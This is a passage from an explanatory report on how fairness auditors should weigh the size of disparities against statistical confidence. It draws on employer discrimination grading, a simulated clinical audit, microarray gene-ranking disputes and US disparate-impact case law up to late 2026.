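An experiment on large US employers shows how much that assumption can matter. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) uses data from about 84,000 fictitious job applications, with up to 1,000 sent to each of 108 companies. Each application had a distinctively Black or White name, and the outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days. The paper compares the two groups' contact rates as a ratio for the 97 companies with enough data. On average, these companies contacted White applicants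 about 10% more often, but the typical standard error for a single company was also about 10%.

Simple shrinkage with a formula like the one above ranked the companies substantially worse than the raw estimates did. Companies with noisier estimates tended to discriminate more, so the formula tended to shrink the estimates for the worst discriminators most. The researchers instead modelled how discrimination varied with the standard error, and in effect pulled each estimate towards the average for companies with similarly precise estimates. This ranked the companies better than the raw estimates did. AutoNation had the largest estimated gap, for example, but Genuine Parts ranked worse with the sixth largest because its gap was measured more precisely.

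Even this ranking was unreliable. When every company had its own place, an expected 27% of pairs were in the wrong order. Kline and colleagues therefore allowed ties. Their method calculates the probability that one company discriminates more than another, and scores each possible set of grades as follows:

- A correctly ordered pair earns λ points, where λ is between 0 and 1.
- A wrongly ordered pair costs 1 point.
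- A tied pair earns nothing.

For a single pair, ranking one company above the other is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). The researchers chose a λ of 0.25, which requires 80% confidence. A computer then finds the set of grades with the highest expected score across all pairs. It has to consider the pairs together because ties can conflict. One company may be impossible to separate from either of two others, even though those two clearly differ from each other.

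The companies were sorted into three grades. Two got the worst grade, with an average gap of 24%, fourteen got the best, with an average gap of 3%, and the other 81 shared the middle grade. Only 3.9% of all pairs were expected to be in the wrong order, but this figure is low largely because most pairs are tied and tied pairs can't be wrong. Of the roughly 28% of pairs that the grades do order, about one in seven is expected to be wrong.

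The grades became more informative when the model also used each company's industry, which accounted for more than half of the variation in discrimination.

| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Companies with the best grade | 14 | 11 |
| Share of all pairs in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Share of variation explained by the grades | 25% | 70% |

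With industry included, the grades order about 57% of pairs, and roughly one in ten of those is expected to be wrong.

When grades take industry into account, a company with noisy data can get a grade that mostly reflects its competitors. Disney's estimated gap slightly favoured Black applicants but had a large standard error, and the first report card gave it the middle grade. The second, which used industry, gave it the worst grade because the jobs sampled were mainly in its shops and other retailers in its category discriminated heavily. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that using industry can make estimates worse for companies unlike others in their field.

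λ determines how finely the grades separate companies. At 0, every company gets the same grade, and at 1 the method produces a nearly complete ranking. The score also penalizes all mistakes equally, so confusing two companies with nearly equal gaps counts as much as confusing the best with the worst.

With λ still at 0.25 and true gaps assumed to have a spread of 5 points, this method gives A to D just two grades. B, C and D get the worse grade, and A gets the better one. The probability that B's true gap is larger than C's is only 53%, and the probability that it is larger than D's is 72%, both below the 80% threshold. If the size of the gap is what matters, the data support investigating B, C and D before A, but not a firm order among those three.

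## What happens when the orderings are compared on the same data?

Each way of combining the two orderings requires someone to choose a number, so it would help to compare the orderings on data where researchers know which gaps are real. Such comparisons are scarce in fairness auditing. The fullest one comes from genetics, where statisticians argued for years about the same choice, but a synthetic clinical audit shows the basic pattern.

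### Fifteen attributes in two orders

Roy and colleagues simulated patients for 16 diseases, trained a model to predict each disease, and audited the predictions by 15 attributes. For each attribute, they recorded the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome to see how often chance alone produced a gap that large, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results.

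The table lists selected attributes in descending order of average gap. "Cases" are patients with the disease, and R is the gap divided by its minimum detectable gap.

| Attribute | Gap (points) | Cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap (points) | R | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70.3 | 3 | 102 | 0.7 | Not tested |
| Income and race combined | 64.1 | Under 1 | 298 | 0.2 | Not tested |
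| Insurance and disability combined | 58.1 | 9 | 62 | 0.9 | Not tested |
| Area deprivation | 54.2 | 7 | 67 | 0.8 | 16 of 16 |
| Insurance | 50.9 | 39 | 29 | 1.8 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 60 | 0.5 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 | 1.2 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 33 | 0.3 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 9.5 | 112 | 17 | 0.6 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 149 | 15 | 0.2 | 0 of 16 |

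The two orderings agree only loosely. Across the 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The gap for race was 50% larger than the gap for food security, but it was significant in fewer diseases. Race split the patients into five groups, the smallest with about nine cases, while food security split them into two groups with at least 123 cases each.

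The three combined attributes had the largest gaps, so ordering by size would put all three at the top. Nobody tested them, because the researchers had not set a minimum group size in advance. With three cases in a group, the true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a gap of 70 points can easily occur by chance.

The size ordering was broadly stable across diseases. Area deprivation, income, insurance and education had the four largest gaps among the single attributes for every disease. But the exact order of the first three held for only 7 of the 16 diseases, so an auditor could reasonably treat all four as tied.

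### Does dividing by the minimum detectable gap reconcile the orderings?

Roy and colleagues propose R as a way to reconcile size and significance. When they ranked attributes by R instead of by gap, the rank correlation with the number of significant results rose from 0.56 to 0.78. However, the minimum detectable gap is 2.8 standard errors, so

R = gap / (2.8 × standard error) = z / 2.8

Ranking by R is therefore ranking by an approximate test statistic, so it should predict significance better than the gap does. The result confirms that group sizes explain much of the disagreement between the orderings, but R gives an auditor the confidence ordering on a different scale. The improvement also comes from few attributes, since ten of the 15 were tied at 16 out of 16.

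The cutoff for calling an attribute underpowered is a bigger problem. The researchers set it at an R of 1, and 12 of the 15 attributes fall below it, but seven of those 12 were significant for all 16 diseases. An R of 1 corresponds to a z of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.005, while significance at the usual 0.05 level requires a z of only 1.96, or an R of 0.7.

Disability was significant everywhere even though its R was only 0.6, probably because the formula underestimates its z. The case counts appear to come from one simulated cohort, whereas the significance test pooled three. Pooling the counts would raise every R by a factor of about 1.7. The formula also uses the smallest group's size for both groups. By contrast, having many groups inflates an attribute's R, because R compares the largest of several gaps with a minimum calculated for a single comparison. For two of the combined attributes,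 the minimum detectable gap exceeds 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a difference between two rates, so an auditor can conclude only that the groups are too small for this formula.

Statisticians have long objected to a closely related calculation called observed power, which is the chance that a repeat study would be significant if the true effect equalled the estimate. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that the p-value completely determines observed power, so reporting it adds no information. The same is true of R if it is calculated from the standard error used in the test.

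| R | z | p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 0.00003 | 99% |

Observed power can lead readers to the wrong conclusion. Its advocates reason that if a study had high power and still found nothing significant, there is probably nothing to find. Age and sex were both non-significant in the clinical audit, but age had the higher R and so the higher observed power. By that reasoning, readers should be more confident that there is no gap for age than for sex, although the evidence of a gap is stronger for age.

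Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating the minimum detectable gap as an upper limit on the true gap. Finding D was not significant and has a minimum detectable gap of 41 points, but its 95% interval extends to 54 points, so the true gap could be larger than 41. The minimum detectable gap is useful for planning how many people to include in an audit, but once the results are in, the interval is a better guide to which gaps remain plausible.

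Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) accepts this objection for a single non-significant result but argues that critics apply it too broadly. An estimate of power is only as accurate as the estimated effect it is based on, whether researchers calculate it before or after a study. When the evidence is very strong, even a cautious estimate of power is high. For finding A, the ends of the interval for the gap imply an 86% to nearly 100% chance that a repeat audit of the same size would also be significant. For C, the range is 6% to 99%, so wide that it is almost useless to an auditor.

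### When does a gap justify action?

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, compared rules for deciding whether to act on a gap. These rules do not put findings in order, but their designers must still decide how much weight to give size and confidence. The combined rule uses the estimated gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold for action, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of people in the relevant group who meet the criterion. It gives one of four recommendations:

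- Mitigate, if the evidence is strong and precise enough to justify changing the system now.
- Collect data, if the gap may be important but the evidence is insufficient.
- Monitor, if there is a possible concern that does not yet justify a change or a special effort to gather data.
- No action, if the evidence does not currently support intervening.

Here is how A to D might fare with a threshold of 2 points. The probabilities assume that every size of gap was equally plausible before the audit.

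| Finding | Probability that the gap exceeds 2 points | Width of 95% interval (points) | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 0% | 0.4 | No action |
| B | 99% | 6 | Mitigate |
| C | 97% | 27 | Collect data |
| D | 94% | 58 | Collect data |

B, C and D have similar probabilities, so the width of the interval distinguishes B from the other two. The probabilities also depend on the starting assumption. Assuming that true gaps vary around zero with a spread of 5 points, the probability stays at 99% for B but falls to 78% for C and 55% for D.

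Fan and Wang tested the rules on simulated audits. A false alarm means recommending mitigation when the true gap does not warrant it, and missed bias means failing to act on one that does.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Combined rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

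Relying on the interval alone produced fewer false alarms than relying on the gap alone, but it missed nearly three times as much bias. The combined rule did much better on both measures. The exact rates warrant some caution, since a rule that always mitigates should miss nothing.

Part of the combined rule's advantage probably comes from having more options. The simpler rules allow only action or no action, while the combined rule also allows monitoring or collecting more data in doubtful cases. A fairer test would add these options to the gap-only rule, for example by allowing more data collection when the gap is moderate.

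The cost comparison also depends on how the researchers priced each mistake. The paper's main text does not print the cost function, but the costs of the three simple rules in the table fit this formula:

cost = 0.5 + false alarm rate + 2 × missed bias rate

Missing real bias therefore seems to count as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the combined rule, the formula gives 0.63, which is 0.33 below the reported cost. The difference is presumably the cost of monitoring and collecting data. If so, the combined rule would lose its advantage over the gap-only rule once those steps cost about 70% more. If missing real bias were 15 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in a hospital, always mitigating would have the lowest cost of the four.

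The rule can also do poorly in settings unlike the one it was tuned for. Fan and Wang tuned it once, then compared it with the best rule in each of five new simulated settings. In four of them, its cost was within 2% of the best. In the fifth, where bias worth acting on was very rare, its cost was 54.5% higher, and the untuned version did better. They explain that evidence builds up slowly in such a setting, so the rule delays action too long. They suggest pooling data from elsewhere, sampling the affected groups more heavily, or acting as a precaution when the possible harm is severe.

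Under ordinary gap thresholds, 32 of 38 audits of benchmark datasets led to a recommendation to mitigate. Under the combined rule, only 8 of those 32 kept that recommendation, while 20 changed to "collect data" and 4 to "monitor". Nobody knows which of the 38 gaps warranted action, so these figures measure how much the advice changes but not whether it improves.

Findings about small groups of job applicants could stay in the "collect data" category indefinitely, because the data might take decades to arrive. An organisation that adopts these categories should therefore set a deadline for each finding in "collect data" and decide in advance what it will do if the evidence is still weak by then.

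### The dispute over gene lists

Geneticists faced the same problem in the 2000s with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers used them to list the genes whose activity differed most between two tissue samples. They could rank the genes by the size of the change, called the fold change, or by the p-value from a t-test, which divides the difference by an estimate of its noise.

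Many of these gene lists seemed impossible to reproduce. In one experiment, results from three brands of microarray on identical samples agreed on only four genes. *Cross-platform comparability of microarray technology* (2005) reanalysed the data and attributed this to both inconsistent measurements and ranking by p-value. When the researchers ranked the same genes by fold change, the results agreed much more.

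The MicroArray Quality Control project then ran a larger test, sending the same two samples, one from human brain tissue and one from a mixture of human cells, to three laboratories for each of five brands of microarray. Each laboratory measured each sample five times. Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared the gene lists from different laboratories using the same brand. Lists ranked by fold change shared nearly 90% of their genes for most brands, even when they contained only 20 genes. Lists of up to 100 genes ranked by p-value shared 20% to 40%.

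The p-value lists were unstable because five measurements give a poor estimate of how much a gene's activity varies. For a gene whose activity truly differs fourfold, Shi and colleagues calculated that the test statistic would average about 23 but could easily fall between 9 and 37, while the estimated fold change would stay between about 3.5 and 4.5. When thousands of genes truly differ, these errors largely determine which ones reach the top of a p-value list.

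In simulations where most true changes were small, long lists ranked by fold change alone contained many genes that did not differ at all. Shi and colleagues therefore recommended using a loose p-value threshold to filter out genes, then ranking the rest by fold change. The same filter-then-rank rule puts C first among the four invented findings.

Critics replied that agreement between lists is a poor measure of quality. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, compared the top 100 genes from two of the brands. The lists shared 14 genes when ranked by p-value and 64 when ranked by fold change. But each of the 86 unshared genes on the p-value lists had changed at least 8.5-fold, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁹. The p-value lists differed because each was a selection from thousands of real differences.

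Chen and colleagues also pointed out that if none of about 12,000 genes truly differed, roughly 600 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Ranking these by fold change would produce a list made up entirely of false positives, though some of the changes might look impressive.

Witten and Tibshirani (2007), in *A comparison of fold-change and the t-statistic for microarray data analysis*, used a deliberately bad statistic to show that an ordering can be reproducible and still put the wrong items first. They cubed the average activity of each gene in each of the two samples and subtracted one result from the other. Lists based on this statistic were even more reproducible than those based on fold change, but much less accurate.

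They then found that which ordering was more accurate depended on how they defined a large difference. Fold change did better when they defined it as the change in average activity, and the t-test did better when they defined it as the change relative to a gene's ordinary variation. They concluded that biologists have to decide which kind of difference matters, because statistics cannot settle it.

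Their paper also describes a compromise that adds a constant to the denominator of the test statistic:

modified statistic = difference / (noise + constant)

This gives the confidence ordering when the constant is zero and the size ordering when the constant is very large. With a constant of 1 percentage point, the order of the four invented findings would be B, C, D, A.

Fold change also lost most of its advantage when the samples were more alike. Kadota and Shimizu (2011), in *Evaluating methods for ranking differentially expressed genes applied to microArray quality control data*, compared the original samples with each other, then did the same with two mixtures of them in proportions of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. The table shows how much the top 100 genes overlapped across three laboratories, with ranges covering the five brands.

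| Ranking method | Original samples | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | 73–85% | 2–23% |
| A t-test with steadier noise estimates | 8–30% | 1–26% |
| Test statistic with an added constant | 42–73% | 5–32% |
| Size of change, weighted by average activity | 81–88% | 39–76% |

Kadota and Shimizu considered the mixtures more realistic, since few biologists compare samples as different as brain tissue and cell lines. The weighted method, which they had developed earlier, held up best. It favours genes with strong signals, much as the cubed statistic does, so its high overlap alone would be weak evidence in its favour. But it also did well when the researchers checked the rankings against results from a different laboratory technique.

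### What carries over to fairness audits

The finding that size orderings reproduce better probably does not carry over to fairness audits. Every gene in these experiments had the same number of measurements, and the t-test performed poorly because five measurements were too few to estimate the noise. An auditor can usually estimate the standard error fairly well from the rates and group sizes. The gap itself is less stable, especially in the small groups that reach the top of a size ordering.

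Suppose an auditor repeats an audit on new applicants. If true gaps have a spread of 5 points and approval rates are near 50%, the correlation between the gaps measured in the two rounds depends heavily on group size.

| People per group | Correlation between the two rounds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 500,000 | Over 0.99 |

Small groups would probably top the size ordering in both rounds, but often not the same ones. The confidence ordering would change much less between rounds. With 500,000 people per group, the same true gaps would give z values with a spread of about 50, while sampling error would move each value by only about 1.

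Witten and Tibshirani's warning then applies to the confidence ordering. An audit that ranks a half-point gap first two years in a row is reproducible, but the gap is still only half a point. Their other conclusion also applies, because whoever is responsible for the system has to say what makes a difference important. Since the harm to each applicant depends on the true gap, the auditor should estimate that gap and use the standard error to judge how far to trust each estimate.

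An auditor can check how stable a list is by splitting the data at random into two halves, ordering the findings in each half and comparing the top ten. If a rule produces two very different lists, investigators should not read much into the exact ranks. Halving the data makes every estimate noisier, so the list from the full data will be somewhat more stable than the lists from the halves. As the gene lists showed, poor overlap does not mean that the findings are false, because a system with dozens of real gaps could produce two different top tens made up entirely of real gaps.

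## Does US discrimination law ask for significance, size or both?

An employer in the United States has to consider how a court would judge a disparity, and federal courts disagree about this. Some ask only whether the disparity is statistically significant, while others also ask whether it is large.

The claims in question concern disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such practices in employment unless the employer can justify them, even if the employer never meant to discriminate. Congress wrote this into the statute in 1991. Tobia (2017), in *Disparate Statistics*, describes three stages of a case:

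1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

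An audit finding is mainly evidence for the first stage. The statute doesn't specify how large or how certain a disparity must be at that stage.

### The two tests and findings A to D

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact, if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group. The rule measures the size of the disparity as a ratio, regardless of how many people were in each group.

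The other test comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case in which the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Judge Kayatta points out in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that courts use "standard deviation" for what statisticians often call the standard error, so the number of standard deviations is the test statistic z. Most federal courts have settled on the usual threshold of 1.96.

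| Finding | Ratio of approval rates | z | Below four-fifths? | Above 1.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 5.0 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.88 | 3.8 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.70 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.50 | 1.7 | Yes | No |

The tests agree only on C. If a court required three standard deviations instead of two, they would disagree on all four findings.

The four-fifths rule on its own produces many false alarms when groups are small. Suppose a fair system approves half of all applicants. With 20 people per group, a given group's measured rate falls below four-fifths of the reference group's about 23% of the time. With 100 per group this happens about 6% of the time, and with 2,000 it almost never happens.

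The Guidelines qualify the four-fifths rule in both directions. A disparity that passes the rule can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A disparity that fails it may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. On this reading, C counts and D probably does not. A, at half a point, and B, at 6 points, depend on whether gaps of those sizes are practically significant, and B has the better case. The result resembles dropping findings that are not statistically significant and ranking the rest by size. But the Guidelines set no minimum for practical significance, so they do not settle the hardest cases.

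### Jones v. City of Boston

The best-known case on the question involved a gap of one percentage point. The Boston Police Department tested officers and cadets for drugs each year using hair samples. Ten Black plaintiffs argued that the test gave false positives for types of hair common among Black people. The table shows positive cocaine tests in selected years and over the whole period, with the number of standard deviations that the city's own experts calculated.

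| Period | Black officers and cadets | White officers and cadets | Gap (points) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 of 521 | 10 of 1,491 | 2.2 | 3.43 |
| 2001 | 3 of 530 | 3 of 1,404 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| 2003 | 6 of 529 | 3 of 1,260 | 0.9 | 2.01 |
| 2006 | 5 of 522 | 2 of 1,289 | 0.8 | 1.95 |
| 1999–2006 | 55 of 4,222 | 30 of 10,835 | 1.0 | 7.14 |

The gap was significant in three of the eight years. It reached significance in 2003 and narrowly missed it in 2006, although the figures for the two years were almost identical. Over the whole period the gap was highly significant, with a z of 7.14. The formula used for findings A to D gives about 5.6, which would not change the outcome. A more serious doubt is that the department tested many of the same people every year, so the results were not independent. The city raised this objection too late and did not estimate how much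 it affected the result.

Each side could choose a measure of the gap that favored its case. Black employees were nearly five times as likely as White employees to test positive, but 98.7% of Black employees passed, compared with 99.7% of White employees. The ratio of pass rates is 0.99, the same as for finding A. At the White rate, about 12 Black employees would have tested positive instead of 55. Employees who tested positive and could not overturn the result lost their jobs unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days.

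The trial court applied the four-fifths rule to the pass rates and ruled for the city. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, reversed that decision and held that the plaintiffs did not have to show practical significance at the first stage.

Kayatta conceded to the city that the Guidelines treat practical significance as relevant. He also accepted that a disparity too small to notice without detailed statistics is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, which disparate-impact law partly exists to uncover. Replacing the practice could also backfire, he acknowledged, because it is hard to be confident that an alternative would shrink an already small gap.

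The court still rejected the requirement, mainly because nobody could define it. Statisticians have a conventional threshold for significance but none for importance, so judges would apply their own sense of what is substantial, and employers could not predict the result.

The four-fifths rule could not solve this problem. Kayatta imagined a police force that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 White officers. Black officers keep their jobs at 82% of the White rate, so the policy passes. A policy that gives raises to 12 White officers and 3 Black officers fails, though it affects far fewer people and far less severely. Comparing firing rates instead would catch the first policy, but it would also flag a force that fired a single Black officer and no White officers.

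Kayatta added that no measure of size could be enough to judge how important a disparity is, because that also depends on what happens to the people affected. Labelling officers as drug users and firing them does more harm than a flaw in one part of a promotion exam.

### Do the later stages screen out small gaps?

The court also reasoned that a separate size requirement was largely unnecessary. Small gaps are hard to prove without large samples, and even a plaintiff with enough data may lose at a later stage. If the employer shows that it needs the practice, the plaintiff must prove, "with equal confidence", that an alternative would have a smaller impact, which is harder when the original gap is small. If the employer has no such need, the court saw little reason to keep a harmful practice just because it harms few people.

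This safeguard works less well than the court suggests, because proving that an alternative is better also depends on sample size. If an employer tries an alternative on as many new people as it judged under the original practice, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about √2 times that of a single gap.

| Finding | z if the alternative removes the gap | z if it halves the gap |
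|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The plaintiffs in A could prove that an alternative removed their half-point gap, but those in C could not do so for a 15-point gap. The third stage therefore screens out claims involving small groups as well as those involving small gaps, unless the alternative, such as choosing people at random, plainly cannot cause a disparity.

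After the plaintiffs won the first stage of the Boston case, the trial court ruled for the city again, and the First Circuit upheld the conclusion that the hair test was job-related, according to DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*. The title of JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans* indicates that the appeals court nevertheless let the case proceed. With a z of 7, the plaintiffs won only a hearing on the employer's reasons and the alternatives, much as a high place on an audit list leads only to an investigation of the finding.

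### Courts that require a larger gap

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has taken the opposite view. In Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D. (1993), it held that a 4.5-point gap was too small when 95% of applicants were selected. It relied on Moore v. Southwestern Bell (1979), in which a 7.1-point gap on employment tests was also too small. By that reasoning, finding B, at 6 points, would fail at the first stage, while finding A, with a gap a twelfth as large, could pass that stage in Boston.

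Tobia objects that the Fifth Circuit never explained whether a gap of 4.5 points would matter if the employer selected only 30% of applicants. The question is fair, because at a selection rate of 9% the same gap would halve a person's chances of being selected.

The courts on each side are hard to count. Tobia, following an earlier tally, lists the First, Third and Tenth Circuits as opposed to a practical-significance requirement and the Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh as supporting one. The other three have no clear precedent. But Maatman and Riley (2014), on a law firm's class action blog, contrast the First Circuit's decision with the Tenth Circuit's view. Tobia also suspects that the split is smaller than it looks, because courts use "practical significance" to mean two different things.

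What Tobia calls a magnitude inquiry is about whether a gap is large enough to matter, while a confidence inquiry is about how strongly the evidence supports a real gap. In United States v. Virginia (1978), a court found that a gap lacked practical significance because moving two people from failing to passing would have made it statistically insignificant. Contreras v. City of Los Angeles (1981) discussed a similar check, in which moving three people changed the result of the four-fifths rule. Both checks test whether a few people account for the result, so they concern confidence even though the courts described them in terms of size.

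The two checks give different answers on the invented findings. C fails the Virginia check because approving two more people in its group would raise its p-value to 0.06. It passes the Contreras check because three more approvals would raise its ratio only from 0.70 to 0.76. D fails the Contreras check because three more approvals would bring its ratio to exactly 0.80. A passes both, since a few more approvals in a group of 500,000 would barely change its figures.

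### The arguments on each side

Ko, in *Big Enough To Matter*, argues that courts should require only statistical significance, because the practical-significance standard is too vague to apply consistently and other legal doctrines protect employers. As a fallback, Ko proposes that courts presume any statistically significant disparity to be actionable unless someone proves otherwise. Courts could then dismiss a case like A without making every plaintiff argue about size.

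Tobia reaches the same conclusion about the first stage from the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. Title VII refers to "a disparate impact", not a large one. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Court described the first stage as a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". Tobia would allow courts to consider magnitude at the second stage, where the employer must show that a practice is relevant enough to the job to justify its effects.

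Tobia argues, less convincingly, that the four-fifths rule can establish disparate impact but never counts against finding it. Under the Guidelines, agencies will generally not regard a ratio above four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and a plaintiff who relies on an exception has to show practical significance or another special circumstance.

On the other side, Stenger (2015), *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, is described in its title as "a pitch for practical significance". Eissenstat (2016) makes the case in more detail in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, arguing that employers may have to spend heavily to find out whether their practices cause even tiny deviations. Eissenstat also argues that the four-fifths rule and significance tests often give opposite results, so judges can choose the one that supports the outcome they prefer. The article cites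 Supreme Court decisions that refer to "gross" or "sufficiently substantial" disparities, but the second phrase comes from a sentence about disparities substantial enough to suggest causation, which in Tobia's terms is closer to a question of confidence.

The strongest support for a size requirement comes from simulations. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva (2013), in *Unintended Consequences of EEO Enforcement Policies*, found that under significance tests, a finding of adverse impact depends more on the number of applicants than on how much a procedure discriminates. They conclude that it is "worse to be big than to be bad". Findings A and D fit this description because the employer with the half-point gap is exposed to a claim and the employer with the 25-point gap is not.

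Both sides have identified a real problem. A significance test alone penalises large employers for trivial gaps, and an undefined size requirement lets a judge dismiss any gap that seems small. An employer or regulator could solve much of the second problem by publishing a tolerance for gap size before an audit, since a court cannot easily invent one during a trial.

### The four-fifths rule in software and in New York City

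The four-fifths rule is a convenient fairness metric for hiring software because a program can check automatically whether each ratio reaches 0.8. But the Supreme Court has called it a rule of thumb, and a developer who adjusts a model until every ratio passes could still face a claim over a statistically significant gap. The result may also not hold for new applicants, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model.

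When a developer calculates the ratio across a whole product, a good result can also hide bad ratios for individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. A Title VII plaintiff has to identify a particular practice, so a good overall ratio offers little protection to an employer with a bad ratio for its own position.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits to report an impact ratio, which compares each category's selection rate with that of the most selected category. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test. Ranking groups by impact ratio therefore ranks them by size of disparity, and small groups tend to appear near the worst end because their ratios vary more by chance.

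The law's only safeguard against that noise is the 2% rule, which lets auditors leave out small categories. In a population of one million, an auditor could drop B, C and D, whose groups make up 0.2% or less. The report would then contain only A, with an impact ratio of 0.99, and readers would see almost no disparity. If the auditor included all four, readers would see a ratio of 0.50 for D, but nothing would tell them that it is based on five approvals out of 20.

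### The position in late 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office objects that the Guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The office reads Title VII to cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

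The opinion makes cases harder for plaintiffs at each stage:

- At the first stage, they must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
- At the second, the employer needs to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Justice Department lists aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores among the practices that employers may use.
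- At the third, plaintiffs must offer evidence of an alternative that is equally effective and has less impact.

None of these changes sets a minimum gap or a minimum z-score. But requiring signs of intent would in practice favour larger gaps, for the reason Kayatta gave in the Boston case. A half-point gap in a group of 500,000 is very weak evidence that anyone intended it, even though it is strong evidence of a difference.

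The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them. Decisions such as Jones and Frazier remain precedents in their circuits until a court overrules them. The Guidelines never bound courts either, because, as the EEOC acknowledges, its power under Title VII to issue rules with the force of law covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Courts follow the Guidelines only as far as they find them persuasive.

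Other agencies have started to abandon the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations and cited the June opinion. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change dates to July 31 and is likely to have limited practical effect on private employers. The Labor Department then rescinded its rules on affirmative action by federal contractors in a Federal Register (2026) notice scheduled for August 21. According to HR Daily Advisor, those were the department's only regulations that included the Guidelines, and the rescission took effect on October 26.

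The EEOC plans to rescind its own version of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not yet issued the rule and that the federal regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Anyone relying on the Guidelines should check whether the EEOC has since issued it. The EEOC says the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

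### What this changes for an auditor

The four-fifths rule is losing official backing, while the significance test rests on court decisions that an agency cannot rescind. An auditor estimating an employer's exposure to a Title VII claim should therefore give z more weight than a ratio of 0.8, and should find out what else the local appeals court requires. A is a legal risk for an employer in Boston even though the disparity is small, while even B may not be a risk for an employer in Houston. New York City's requirement to publish impact ratios is separate from the federal Guidelines, so an employer there still needs them.

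The June opinion also gives auditors a reason to measure gaps at each step of a selection process. Suppose a hiring system approves 44% of one group and 50% of another, as in B, after a résumé filter, a test and an interview. The 6-point gap does not show which step caused it, and a plaintiff would have to identify that step. Separate findings for the three steps would be more useful to both sides, although the list would be longer and the later comparisons would include fewer people.

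Legal risk is still a poor guide for ranking all the findings. Courts decide whether a gap crosses a threshold, and they have no reason to rank a gap with a z of 5 above one with a z of 3.8. A claim over D would probably fail for lack of evidence, but the employer's system could still be treating those 20 people unfairly.

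## How should both orderings be shown to the people who decide what to investigate?

The people who decide what to investigate may be product managers, lawyers or executives, and few of them will work out the size of a gap from a test statistic. Research on practitioners mostly covers how teams set up an audit, and rarely how they choose among the findings. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, and found that the solutions in the research literature only partly matched the problems product teams faced.

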